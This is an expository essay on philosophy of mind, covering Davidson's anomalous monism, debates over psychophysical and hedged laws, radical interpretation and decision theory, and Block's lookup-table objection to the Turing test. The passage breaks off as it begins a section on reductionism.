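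Davidson thought that rationality plays a similar role for attitudes. Suppose a woman says that it will rain, picks up an umbrella, and then hangs out her washing. We can't settle what she believes from each of these signs separately, so we look for an account that makes sense of them together. Perhaps the washing line is under a roof, or she was joking about the rain. Davidson argued that we have to find people largely consistent and right. Interpreters also use this rule, known as the principle of charity, as a working method. If we find too much confusion in someone, we lose our grounds for attributing any particular belief to them, including a mistaken one.

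We decide what people believe partly by asking what it would be reasonable for them to believe, but we don't measure a rod by asking what length would be reasonable. The evidence for a mental description can therefore conflict with the evidence for a physical one. Suppose it were a strict law that anyone in a certain brain state believes that it will rain. A scanner finds this state in the woman, but everything she says and does makes better sense if she expects a dry day. We must then either ignore what makes sense of her or accept that the law has an exception. Davidson concluded that no strict laws can connect mental and physical descriptions as long as we think of people as rational.

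The argument depends on rationality and not just on the interdependence of attitudes, since Davidson acknowledged that physical concepts are interdependent too. It also doesn't depend on indeterminacy, where several incompatible attributions fit all the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if three sets of beliefs fitted a woman's behaviour equally well, we could still write a law linking her physical state to having either the first, second or third set.

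Jaegwon Kim tried to state the argument more exactly in 1985. Let M1 be the beliefs that *p* and that *p* entails *q*, and let M2 be the belief that *q*. Kim took it to be a necessary principle that anyone with M1 also has M2, because we cannot make sense of someone who has M1 without M2. Suppose that strict laws pair M1 with a physical state P1, and M2 with a physical state P2. By substitution, we can derive a physical law that P1 leads to P2. Physical laws are contingent, meaning they could have been different. But the substitution works in reverse, so a contingent law of physics would explain a necessary principle of reason. Kim thought we have to give up the laws pairing mental with physical states to avoid this result.

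But people sometimes believe *p*, believe that *p* entails *q*, and fail to conclude that *q*, because they are tired or have never considered the two beliefs together. If Kim's principle describes what people actually believe, it is a strict psychological law, and Davidson denied that there are any. If it describes only what they ought to believe, we can't derive a law from it about which physical states will occur.

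The handbook entry gives another version of Kim's argument, in which laws connecting brain states to beliefs would bring the standards of physics into psychology. If we attributed beliefs without considering whether they were reasonable, the set might be incoherent. Brian McLaughlin and others have replied that the laws might still preserve the rational pattern. A pocket calculator gets its sums right even though the physical laws it obeys make no reference to arithmetic.

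### Two meanings of "rationality"

Davidson's argument may seem convincing only because the meaning of "rationality" changes halfway through. Jackman makes this charge in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, using an imaginary device called a cerebroscope, which describes anyone's brain state in as much detail as we want. Suppose that whenever it has detected a certain state, the person has believed that rhubarb is nourishing. Davidson would deny that this correlation is a law. Jackman compares the case to a world in which every rook anyone has seen is a small wooden tower. A piece is a rook because of how it moves in chess, so we might still find one with a different shape. Similarly, the cerebroscope might detect the rhubarb state in someone who could not reasonably hold the belief, and Davidson would then refuse to attribute that belief to her.

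Jackman considers two standards of reasonableness. On what he calls the robust conception, a rational person is consistent, draws every consequence of her beliefs and follows the evidence. Nobody meets this standard, and we regularly attribute beliefs to people that conflict with remote consequences of their other beliefs, so such a conflict would be a poor reason to overrule the cerebroscope. On the minimal conception, rationality includes only the inferences that all minds are disposed to make. We might well have to reject a cerebroscope reading that violated this standard, but a physical theory could incorporate it.

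The philosopher Brian Loar listed fifteen logical constraints on the brain's functional organisation, that is, on how its states interact, whatever they are made of. One is that anyone who believes "neither *p* nor *q*" does not believe *p* and does not believe *q*. A cerebroscope that read functional states subject to these constraints could never report beliefs that broke them. Jackman concludes that Davidson needs minimal rationality for his premise that rationality controls which mental states we attribute, but robust rationality for his premise that physics has no counterpart to it.

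Davidson could reply that he had neither in mind. He required "a large degree of consistency" across a person's attitudes, which allows for lapses. This is closer to how we treat people, since we can easily understand someone with one unreasonable belief, but not someone whose beliefs are all unreasonable. Yet if every mind has to meet this standard, Jackman can ask again why a functional theory could not capture it. John McDowell answers that rationality includes weighing evidence and reasons for action, and that nobody can reduce its requirements to a set of rules. Even if he is right, his point is about how people ought to think, whereas a strict law would describe how they do think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no clear way to infer one from the other.

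Jackman's objection does not affect the simpler argument that psychology isn't closed. A stroke can always stop a woman who expects rain from taking an umbrella. But a stroke need not be an exception to a law that pairs her expectation with a functional state at the same moment, because it may remove both together. Davidson needed the argument from rationality to rule out such pairings, and he has no convincing reply to Jackman's objection to that argument.

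### Whether physics is any better off

Patrick Suppes had carried out experiments on decision making with Davidson, and agreed with him that psychology does not reduce to physics. But Davidson had also distinguished psychology from physics by saying that psychology deals with open, indeterministic and holistic systems. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes (1985) argued that this describes modern physics just as well. Quantum mechanics is probabilistic, and field theories are holistic. Measurement disturbs quantum systems, so even if there are closed systems in physics, we may never be able to observe one. Even in classical mechanics, nobody has a satisfactory deterministic solution for the motion of three bodies that attract one another.

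Most of this is compatible with *Mental Events*, where Davidson allowed for probabilistic strict laws and for holism in physics. He also required a closed theory rather than a closed system. When a measuring instrument disturbs an electron, the instrument is physical too, so physicists can describe the disturbance in physical terms. Psychologists can't describe a stroke in psychological terms. Still, Davidson was comparing actual psychology with a completed physics that nobody has. Keil quotes Klee's objection that if Davidson's conditions were correct, there could be no purely physical laws either.

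Suppes also offered examples of precise psychological laws. Davidson had said that the statistical laws of physics are serious because the theory itself gives sharply fixed probabilities, and he doubted that psychology could match this. Suppes pointed to mathematical theories of learning. In one simple model, a child either has or has not learned a concept. Before learning it, she answers correctly with probability *p*. On each trial there is a probability *c* that she learns it, after which she always answers correctly. The probability of a correct answer on trial *n* is then:

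P(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)^(*n* − 1)

If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, this probability rises from 0.5 on the first trial to 0.6 on the second and about 0.93 on the tenth. The model also gives the probability that a child makes her last mistake on any given trial. Suppes had applied it to children learning elementary mathematical concepts, such as the isosceles triangle. The experimenters never showed the same display twice, so the children could not succeed by memorising a response to each one.

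This is good evidence that psychology can have quantitative laws about the moment when a child grasps a concept, even though nobody observes that moment directly. But the laws aren't strict, because the theory leaves the values of *p* and *c* open, and a child who falls ill halfway through the experiment will not follow the curve.

Suppes and Davidson also disagreed about how much we can learn from choices. If a man takes an apple instead of a pear, Davidson wrote, he may prefer what is red, what is on his left, or what he saw first. Repeating the test helps, but we still have to know what the man counts as the same choice, and Davidson thought that this required interpreting his speech. Suppes replied that physicists face the same problem in finding out which force is moving a particle, and solve it by designing experiments to rule out other causes. An experimenter can swap the fruits or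 paint the pear red. Psychologists study animals' preferences in this way, without any speech to interpret. Such experiments can narrow down what someone wants, which Davidson hardly denied. But experimenters have to decide which alternatives are worth testing, and with people they rely on assumptions about what a person might sensibly care about.

### What mental properties have left to do

Kim's best-known objection to anomalous monism is that it makes the mental causally irrelevant. He made it in *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989), which attacks non-reductive views in general. Suppose that the most newsworthy event of the day is an explosion that destroys a bridge. That event caused the bridge to collapse, but its being newsworthy had nothing to do with the collapse. Davidson held that the woman's expectation of rain caused her arm to move, and that the strict law covering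 the two events mentions only physical properties. So perhaps its being an expectation of rain mattered as little as the explosion's being newsworthy. *Causal Inheritance2*, a set of notes on Kim's work, quotes his test for a real mental property, which is that it must enable an event to enter into causal relations that it would not otherwise have had.

This threatens Davidson's 1963 account of reasons. On that account, if the woman expects rain and also wants to return the umbrella to her neighbour, she acts for whichever reason causes her to take it. But we mention the rain because we think *what* she expected made a difference. If only the physical properties of her expectation caused her to take the umbrella, we have identified the cause without explaining why it had this effect.

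Davidson replied that causation holds between events, however we describe them, so he saw no sense in asking whether an event caused something as a mental or as a physical event. But the question seems to make sense in the bridge example, where the force of the explosion mattered in a way that its news value didn't. Davidson also appealed to supervenience, the idea that two events cannot differ mentally without also differing physically. If the woman had not expected rain, something physical about her would have been different too, and she might have left the umbrella where it was.

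But supervenience seems to bring strict laws back. If events that are physically alike must also be mentally alike, then a full enough physical description of an event guarantees its mental properties. Davidson suggested at one point that these connections too are hedged. Philosophers still dispute whether this solves the problem. In *A dilemma for anomalous monism*, McLaughlin (2015) considers the charge that supervenience must be either too weak to explain how the mental depends on the physical or too strong for anomalous monism. He rejects this as a false dilemma but thinks a related one remains unresolved.

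A more promising defence is that a property can make a causal difference by figuring in a hedged law. If only the properties in strict laws made a causal difference, an event's being an earthquake would make no difference to whether it knocked down a house. Most philosophers would rather give up Kim's conclusion about minds than accept that one about earthquakes. But if hedged laws are enough to make a property causally relevant, it is harder to see why every cause needs a strict law behind it, and Davidson's argument that mental events are physical depends on that principle.

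### Laws with exceptions

Most sciences manage without strict laws. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, explained why we should expect this of any science other than basic physics. His example was Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. People can pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. The law can still be true of all of them because it concerns their role in exchange.

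This variety also explains the exceptions. Expecting rain may be one state in the woman's brain and another in her husband's. Under strict physical laws, nearly all such states might cause the movements of someone taking an umbrella, but a few might not, such as one that occurs during a seizure. The psychological generalisation would then have exceptions even though the physical laws had none. We could remove the exceptions by treating each physical version of the expectation as a separate psychological state, but we would lose the generalisation about people who expect rain. Fodor thought it better to keep the generalisation and use a more basic science to explain the exceptions.

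Fodor agreed with Davidson that individual mental events can be physical without any strict laws pairing mental with physical kinds. But Fodor's explanation applies to money as well as to minds, so on his account the lack of strict laws does not distinguish the mental. McGinn, in *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, makes a similar comparison with sharks. Ocean temperature affects plankton, which affect sardines, then tuna, then the sharks that eat the tuna. No strict law links temperature with the survival of sharks, because many other things can affect each step. McGinn accepts that there are no strict psychophysical laws, and now finds this "unsurprising and rather banal".

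Not everyone accepts that a hedged law is a law. In 1991 Stephen Schiffer and Fodor debated whether hedged psychological generalisations have conditions under which they are true. Fischer Servi reviews the dispute in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*. If "other things being equal" means only "unless it doesn't happen", a hedged law can never be false. On Fodor's account, a hedged law implies that some further condition, together with the one stated in the law, guarantees the result. Keil objects that this makes little progress until someone specifies the further condition. Earman and Roberts (1999) think it is a mistake to look for truth conditions for hedged laws at all. Todorović and Bregant (2025) argue in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds* that Fodor made the special sciences too independent of one another, because cognitive science succeeds by combining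 explanations from different levels. They are objecting to the separation of psychology from neuroscience, not to psychological generalisations with exceptions.

We may not need to decide what counts as a law to use these generalisations. According to Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, a generalisation with exceptions can still explain if it would continue to hold under a relevant range of changes. An investigator can test the umbrella rule this way, and might find that it holds in another town or season but fails if people begin to use umbrellas as sunshades.

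In 1993 Davidson explicitly allowed hedged laws within psychology and between the mental and the physical, although some of his readers, including Kim and McDowell, took him to deny that there are any psychological laws, even hedged ones. His argument also sets no limit on how reliable hedged laws can be. A rule for inferring people's beliefs about the weather from umbrellas or brain scans might be right ninety-nine times in a hundred, and we can find out only by measuring it. Davidson and Jackman would disagree about the hundredth case, where the scan indicates that a woman expects rain and everything else about her suggests that she doesn't. Davidson would attribute whichever belief made the best sense of her as a whole, while Jackman would be readier to trust the scan, because people are often unreasonable.

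## Working out beliefs and desires from behaviour

Davidson recommended looking for the belief that makes the best sense of someone as a whole, which requires an interpreter to compare whole sets of beliefs and desires. Philosophers have studied how this could work by imagining an interpreter who starts out knowing nothing about what a person thinks or what her words mean. Several of them defend interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make the most sense if we attribute those beliefs and desires to you. If they are right, an interpreter who made perfect sense of someone's behaviour would have nothing left to find out about her beliefs and desires.

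### Translating an unknown language

W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher, imagined a linguist who has to translate a language that no outsider knows, using only the speakers' behaviour and what is happening around them. He called this radical translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* works through an example in which a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist tentatively translates this as "Lo, a rabbit". Suppose she has already worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no. She points to a rabbit of another colour and asks "Gavagai?", and the speaker says "Evet". When she asks the same question about an owl, he says "York". A sentence's stimulus meaning, in Quine's terminology, is the set of stimulations that prompt a speaker to accept or reject it. As far as the linguist can tell, "Gavagai"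 has the same stimulus meaning as "Lo, a rabbit".

A second linguist translates the sentence as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", because he suspects that these people believe in parts but not in wholes. Their answers will never prove him wrong, since wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Pointing to an ear and then to a foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai, wouldn't settle the question. He would first have to translate the word for "same", and Quine noted that he could take it to mean "belongs to the same rabbit as".

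Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate, meaning that there is no right translation, rather than that it is hard to find. He inferred a lack of any fact from a lack of evidence because he thought that observable behaviour could reveal everything there is to meaning. Someone who thinks that the speaker's brain or his past dealings with rabbits could settle what "gavagai" refers to can accept the whole example but reject the conclusion.

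### Solving for belief and meaning together

Davidson called his own version radical interpretation. Lepore and Ludwig (2004) explain in *Donald Davidson* that he wanted to understand the ordinary notion of meaning, while Quine wanted to replace it with something more scientific. Davidson's interpreter looks at the objects and events that the speaker is responding to, rather than matching patterns of stimulation at the sense organs as Quine's linguist does.

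Suppose that the woman with the umbrella speaks only German and the interpreter knows none. She looks out of the window, says "Es regnet" and reaches for her umbrella. If he knew that she believed it was raining, he could work out what the sentence meant. If he knew what it meant, he could work out what she believed. He knows neither, and so, as Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he has to interpret her words and specify her beliefs at the same time. He could proceed as follows:

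1. He finds out which sentences she holds true. Davidson assumed that an interpreter could do this before he knew what any of them meant.
2. He notices that she usually holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near her, and not otherwise.
3. He assumes that most of her beliefs about her surroundings are correct. He infers that on these occasions she believes it is raining, and that her sentence is true if and only if it is raining near her.
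4. He divides her sentences into words and looks for rules that say what each word contributes. A rule for "nicht", for example, lets him predict when she will hold "Es regnet nicht" true, and he can test the prediction.

The third step applies the principle of charity. Without it, the interpreter could take "Es regnet" to mean that the sun is shining and decide that the woman is always wrong about the weather. Seeing her carry an umbrella would not prove him wrong, because he could add that she likes to carry one on fine days. A strange meaning, a false belief and an odd desire can offset one another, so he has to work out meanings, beliefs and desires together.

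Following the principle of charity can lead an interpreter to attribute too many true beliefs. Suppose a neighbour out of sight is spraying the window with a hose, and the woman says "Es regnet". An interpreter who wanted her to be right as often as possible would have some reason to translate this as "Water is running down the window". The philosopher Simon Blackburn distinguishes charity in this sense from a principle of humanity, under which we should make people as intelligible as possible. Anyone might mistake the spray for rain, so under this principle we can attribute to her the false belief that it is raining. This is closer to how we interpret people we know.

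McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that interpretation doesn't require charity. If we could attribute beliefs to people only by making most of them true, the traditional doubts about whether we know anything of the external world or of other minds would not arise, which he finds absurd. His own method starts with what the subject perceives and attributes beliefs and meanings afterwards. Davidson would not have found this consequence absurd, since he thought that beliefs are by their nature mostly true and used this to argue against the sceptic. McGinn's objection still shows how much Davidson was asking of charity. It needs little defence as a working method for translators, but he also wanted to use it to explain what beliefs are.

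Davidson drew conclusions about the nature of belief from the method of interpretation by relying on the idea that a radical interpreter could discover everything a speaker means and believes. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne looked for a good argument for this idea and found none. Even if we must be able to learn any language from its speakers, it does not follow that we could learn it from each of them. Someone who hardly ever talks would give the interpreter very little evidence, though she might have as many beliefs as anyone else.

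### Starting from all the physical facts

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, set the problem differently. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked what Karl believes, desires and means. These facts include the masses and charges of Karl's particles, the fields around them and his whole physical history. They also include facts about what causes what, and about what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine Karl's attitudes, not how we could find out about the attitudes of real people.

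Lewis's solution relies on several principles. His principle of charity, which differs from Davidson's, is that Karl believes and desires roughly what we would have if we had lived his life and received his evidence. It therefore allows for errors that his life would explain. The rationalisation principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reason for what his body does. If his arm goes up, he should have attitudes that make raising it sensible. Once we know his beliefs and desires, we can use further principles to work out what his words mean, for instance by assuming that he generally tries to tell the truth.

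Lewis avoids a problem that Byrne raises for interpreters who see only actual behaviour, because the facts he starts from include what Karl would have done. Suppose that you notice a rabbit while walking through a wood. You don't slow down or turn your head, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. You did believe that there was a rabbit there, since you would have mentioned it to a hunter if you had met one a moment later. But an interpreter who watched your whole walk would have no reason to attribute that belief to you. An interpreter who is an idealised ordinary observer, as Byrne takes Davidson's and Dennett's to be, can therefore miss a belief.

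In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way". Karl, the person being interpreted, belongs to a kind of creature, and facts about others of that kind also bear on what his inner states are.

### Attitudes as patterns in behaviour

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. His main example was a chess computer. We could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, which he called the physical stance, or from what its designers built it to do, which he called the design stance. Both are far too laborious in practice. It is easier to treat the computer as an opponent who knows the rules and wants to win, and to expect it to make a good move. Dennett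 called this the intentional stance.

By 1979 Dennett held that someone believes it will rain if the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour includes that belief, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs. He addressed the objection that this makes everything a believer. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be there, but he pointed out that we learn nothing new by doing so. If we suppose that a woman expects rain and wants to stay dry, however, we can predict that she will take her umbrella, bring in the washing and put off the picnic, without knowing anything about her nerve cells.

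In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs and desires are real patterns in what people do. He held that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing all of it, whether or not anyone notices the pattern. For example, if a row of a thousand dots consists of alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots, with twenty dots out of place, describing the blocks and listing the exceptions is much shorter than listing the colour of every dot. Similarly, Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a woman's body would predict all her movements, but they would miss something real if they did not see that she expected rain.

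The same data can contain more than one pattern. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella but leaves her washing outside. One interpreter might say that she expected rain and forgot about the washing, and another that she expected a dry day and took the umbrella from habit. The two interpreters treat different pieces of behaviour as exceptions, and they may predict her equally well overall. Dennett thought that there need not be any further fact about which of them is right, which leaves it unclear how much of a realist he was. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how complicated an interpretation must be to find a given pattern in a physical system. If a short computer program can do the interpreting, the system really has the pattern. If the program has to be very long, the pattern may come more from the program than from the system.

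### Choices, probabilities and utilities

"Making sense" of someone is a vague standard, and different interpreters may apply it differently. Lewis and Davidson both hoped that decision theory would make it exact. Decision theory describes how strongly someone believes things by probabilities, and how much she wants things by numbers called utilities. If the only uncertainty is whether it will rain, the expected utility of an act is:

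(probability of rain × utility of the act in rain) + (probability of dry weather × utility of the act in dry weather)

A rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility. An interpreter has to work backwards from her choices to her probabilities and utilities. Representation theorems seem to make this possible. They start from axioms about preferences, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there are probabilities and utilities such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

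The trouble is that there may be more than one such set of numbers. Suppose that the woman takes her umbrella, and consider two interpretations of her:

| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella, if it rains | 6 | 12 |
| Utility of leaving it, if it rains | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella, if it stays dry | 4 | 8/3 |
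| Utility of leaving it, if it stays dry | 6 | 4 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 3 | 3 |

On the first interpretation, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, and leaving it has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. On the second, taking it has 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 8/3 = 5, and leaving it has 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3. The woman in the second interpretation thinks rain is half as likely, but she cares twice as much about what happens to her if it rains.

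We can construct an interpretation that fits her choices for any probability of rain between 0 and 1. If we halve the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.25, we double every utility in the rain. The probability of dry weather rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so we multiply every utility in the dry by two thirds. The expected utility of every possible act stays the same, so we can't choose between the interpretations by offering her more choices. Suppose she doesn't mind whether she wins £10 if it rains or £10 if it stays dry. She may think the two equally likely, or she may think rain less likely but value money three times as much when it rains, perhaps because she would need a taxi.

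If we assume that £10 is worth the same to her in any weather, we can rule out the second interpretation and infer from her indifference that she gives rain a probability of 0.5. But that assumption is about what she wants, which is part of what we were trying to find out.

### What the theorems require

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what a person believes. They ask whether all the physical facts, together with any existing theorem, would determine it, as interpretationists need. They argue that each theorem fails in at least one of three ways: it leaves the beliefs undetermined, it requires conditions that no real person meets, or it relies on information that the physical facts do not supply.

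Lewis and Davidson both appealed to a theory by Richard Jeffrey, in which people have preferences between propositions, roughly according to how welcome each would be as news. Something certain is no news, so its utility is 0. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that preferences in this theory fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Suppose the woman gives a pay rise a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 1, and a visit from her sister a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 0.2. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + *u*/2, where *u* is its utility, and divide its utility by the same amount. The pay rise then has a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 2/3, and the visit has a probability of 0.55 and a utility of 2/11. The products are still 0.4 and 0.1, and all her preferences are the same, but she now thinks the pay rise is more likely than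 the visit instead of less likely.

This would not work if some of the things she considered were bad enough to make 1 + *u*/2 zero or negative. If there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for her, no adjustment of this kind would work, and her preferences would determine her beliefs. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are unlimited. An interpretationist who relied on this solution would also have to say that nobody could have beliefs without such desires, which they find even harder to believe.

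Leonard Savage's theory gives a unique set of probabilities, but it requires people to have preferences about acts that have the same consequence whatever happens. The woman, for example, would need to have preferences about an act that gets her soaked by rain even if it doesn't rain. Later work reduced the number of such acts to two. But if she thinks a meteorite might kill everyone, there must still be an act that would have the same consequence for her whether or not it did. Nobody could offer her that choice, and she may have no preference about it.

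Two other proposals add information. Richard Bradley includes preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. People plausibly have such preferences, but no choice between meals, such as chicken with wine or beef with beer, would show an observer which conditional someone would rather were true. James Joyce adds facts about which of two propositions a person is more confident of, and does not try to derive them from her preferences. This solves the mathematical problem, but an interpreter would need to know some of her beliefs before starting.

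Davidson hoped to avoid some of these difficulties by asking which of two sentences the speaker would prefer to be true, before the interpreter knows what either sentence means. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are puzzled about how this would work, since the speaker might choose a sentence because she believes it or because she wants it to be true. If the method doesn't settle her degrees of belief, it also doesn't settle which sentences she holds true, which the interpreter needs to know before applying Davidson's principle of charity.

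These objections are strong against the claim that choices alone determine beliefs. They matter much less when we interpret our neighbours, because we can ask the woman how likely she thinks rain is and will usually understand her answer.

### More constraints on interpretation

Charity could help an interpreter choose between the two interpretations in the umbrella example. If the woman has just heard a forecaster give an even chance of rain, 0.5 is the more reasonable degree of belief in rain, so Lewis would prefer the first interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that an interpreter can't use her evidence this way until he knows what she takes it to be and what she believed before receiving it, and both of these are facts about her mind.

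Robert Williams has developed the most detailed answer. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), he says the correct interpretation of someone is the one that makes her most responsive to reasons. This includes learning from experience and preferring good explanations to bad ones, as well as choosing suitable means to her ends and avoiding contradictions. He accounts for her evidence separately, holding that perceptual states get their content from their biological function. Roughly, a visual state represents something red and round if its function is to occur in response to red, round things. An interpreter could then know what the woman sees before knowing what she believes.

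Williams wants the richer standard partly because of what he calls the bubble puzzle. Everything the woman perceives or affects lies within a limited region around her, however large. We could interpret her as having ordinary beliefs about that region and bizarre ones about everything beyond it, and her actions would make just as much sense. Williams thinks the bizarre interpretation is wrong because she would be unreasonable to believe that the world changes completely where her experience stops.

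Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, doubts that such standards determine what people believe. We can easily imagine someone with no morals, and almost as easily someone who never learns from experience. A woman who saw dark clouds and expected a dry day because such clouds had always brought rain before would be very odd, but we could understand her if her actions fitted her expectation. It is much harder to imagine someone who cannot make the simplest deductions or who never does what she thinks will get her what she wants. Chalmers also thinks that Williams could solve the bubble puzzle with fewer resources. If perception already gives the woman in the puzzle a concept of being a metre apart, she can use it to think about things far outside the bubble.

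Even if we accept Williams's standard, we may not be able to use it to work out how likely the woman thinks rain is. People can reasonably mind getting wet a lot or a little, so if she heard no forecast and saw only a few clouds, she is sensible on both interpretations. By favouring the reasonable belief, we also risk treating people as more reasonable than they are. We would be wrong about those who distrust every forecast, for example, unless the rest of their behaviour revealed that distrust.

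Another proposal is to look inside the head. Williams and Chalmers both consider the hypothesis that people think in a language of thought, with symbols in the brain that combine like words. The interpreter could then ask which content for each symbol makes the best sense of all the thoughts in which it occurs. This gives him far more evidence than the woman's movements do. Chalmers suggests that it also changes the theory into something close to inferentialism, the view that a symbol gets its content from the inferences that involve it. But inner facts also need interpretation. Someone who found a quantity in the woman's brain that rose and fell with the cloud cover would still have to decide whether it measured how likely she thought rain was or how much she dreaded it. The same difficulty arises in interpreting the internal activity of AI systems.

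An interpretationist can instead accept that some beliefs are indeterminate. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison is hard to apply here because the two interpretations of the pay rise differ on which event the woman thinks more likely, whereas changing scales never changes which of two days was hotter. Lewis tolerated indeterminacy only where a person's attitudes really are unsettled, as they might be in a compulsive thief with confused desires. He thought that if his principles left any other attitudes indeterminate, we had not yet found all the principles.

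### Block's machine

The problems so far concern which beliefs someone has. Ned Block questioned whether behaviour can show that something has any beliefs at all. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some philosophers went further and held that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

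A judge can type only finitely many messages in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long conversations. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, such as the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one and types the next line. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Whatever the judge types, the answer makes sense. Yet Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks up what somebody else has thought of. He extended the argument to a robot that behaves like a person in every situation by treating sensory inputs and movements as finite sets too.

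Nobody could build the machine. On one estimate Block considered, its list would contain 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that this doesn't matter, because if intelligence just is the ability to answer sensibly, then an unintelligent machine that answers sensibly must be impossible in principle, like a married bachelor. The one-hour limit isn't essential either, since programmers could in principle make a list for a test of any fixed length, and people cannot talk for ever.

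Block accepted that creatures with minds built differently from ours can be intelligent. If we met Martians who behaved as we do but processed information quite differently, he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they think. He claimed only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour does not count as intelligent. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but we stop being impressed when we learn how he does it.

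According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, philosophers often present the machine, now known as "Blockhead", as a decisive objection to that test. It also threatens Dennett's claim that having beliefs is just being predictable by the intentional stance. If we ask the machine about the weather, it may say that it expects rain, and if we then ask about its washing, it may say that someone should bring it in. We can predict these answers very well by taking the intentional stance.

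One reply is to accept that the machine has beliefs. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives the best reason to take this seriously. Suppose psychologists wrote a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers often speed up a program by working out some of its results in advance and storing them. If they did this for every possible conversation, they would end up with Block's table, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argues that if we would say the original program had beliefs, we should say the same of the faster version.

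This answers Block's remark that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers, but it does not show that the table thinks. If the original program did any thinking, it did so while producing the replies, and the table might be only a record of the results, like a recording of a conversation. McDermott himself concludes only that we cannot dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

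Interpretationists can also limit their claim to the real world. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing this way. As they read him, Turing did not define thinking, and claimed only that any actual machine that did well in his test would think. A machine too large to exist is not a counterexample to that claim. But on this limited claim, such behaviour is only a reliable sign of thought, and behaving that way need not be the same thing as having beliefs.

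Williams accepts Block's verdict and explains it by what is inside the machine. When a person expects rain, that expectation can combine with a wish to stay dry and lead her to take an umbrella, or with a wish to save the washing and lead her to bring it in. No state in Block's machine plays both roles. The whole conversation so far directly determines the next line, and the remarks about rain and washing agree only because whoever or whatever compiled the table made them agree. Williams therefore holds that the correct interpretation of a person cannot be correct for the machine, because the machine has no corresponding states to interpret. Lewis's approach allows the same answer, since his physical facts included everything inside Karl.

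Block would count this as conceding his point, since it makes having beliefs depend partly on how something produces its behaviour. But an interpretationist could accept this and keep much of the view. Byrne notes that an interpreter can accept that certain inner facts would rule someone out as a believer, and still work out what everyone else believes by making sense of what they do. On this view, we are right to judge whether the woman expects rain by her words and actions, although we would change our minds if we found that a table was producing them.

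## The claim that brain mechanisms are the real explanation of behaviour

Block's machine suggests that it matters how something produces its behaviour, not only whether the behaviour makes sense. Reductionists go much further. They hold that the real explanation of why a woman reached for the umbrella is how her brain moved her hand, and that saying she expected rain is at best a rough summary of that explanation.

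Reductionists can start from facts that few people dispute. Her hand moved because muscles contracted, and the muscles contracted because nerve cells signalled to them. Nobody has found a step in this chain that is caused by anything other than cells and molecules. Her expectation of rain also depends on her brain, since a stroke can remove it. Physicists have had great success in explaining heat by the motion of molecules. And experimenters can now show that particular cells affect what an animal does. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, describe experiments in which researchers identify the nerve cells that are active while an animal learns something, and later switch the same cells on artificially. This is enough to make the animal behave as it learned to. If reductionists are right, explaining the woman's action by her reasons is like predicting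 the weather from the colour of the sky, which often works but doesn't explain the weather.

### Three claims about minds and their parts

The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished three kinds of reduction, which Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, applies to the brain:

- Constitutive reduction is the claim that minds consist of physical parts, and that what a person can do depends on those parts and their properties.
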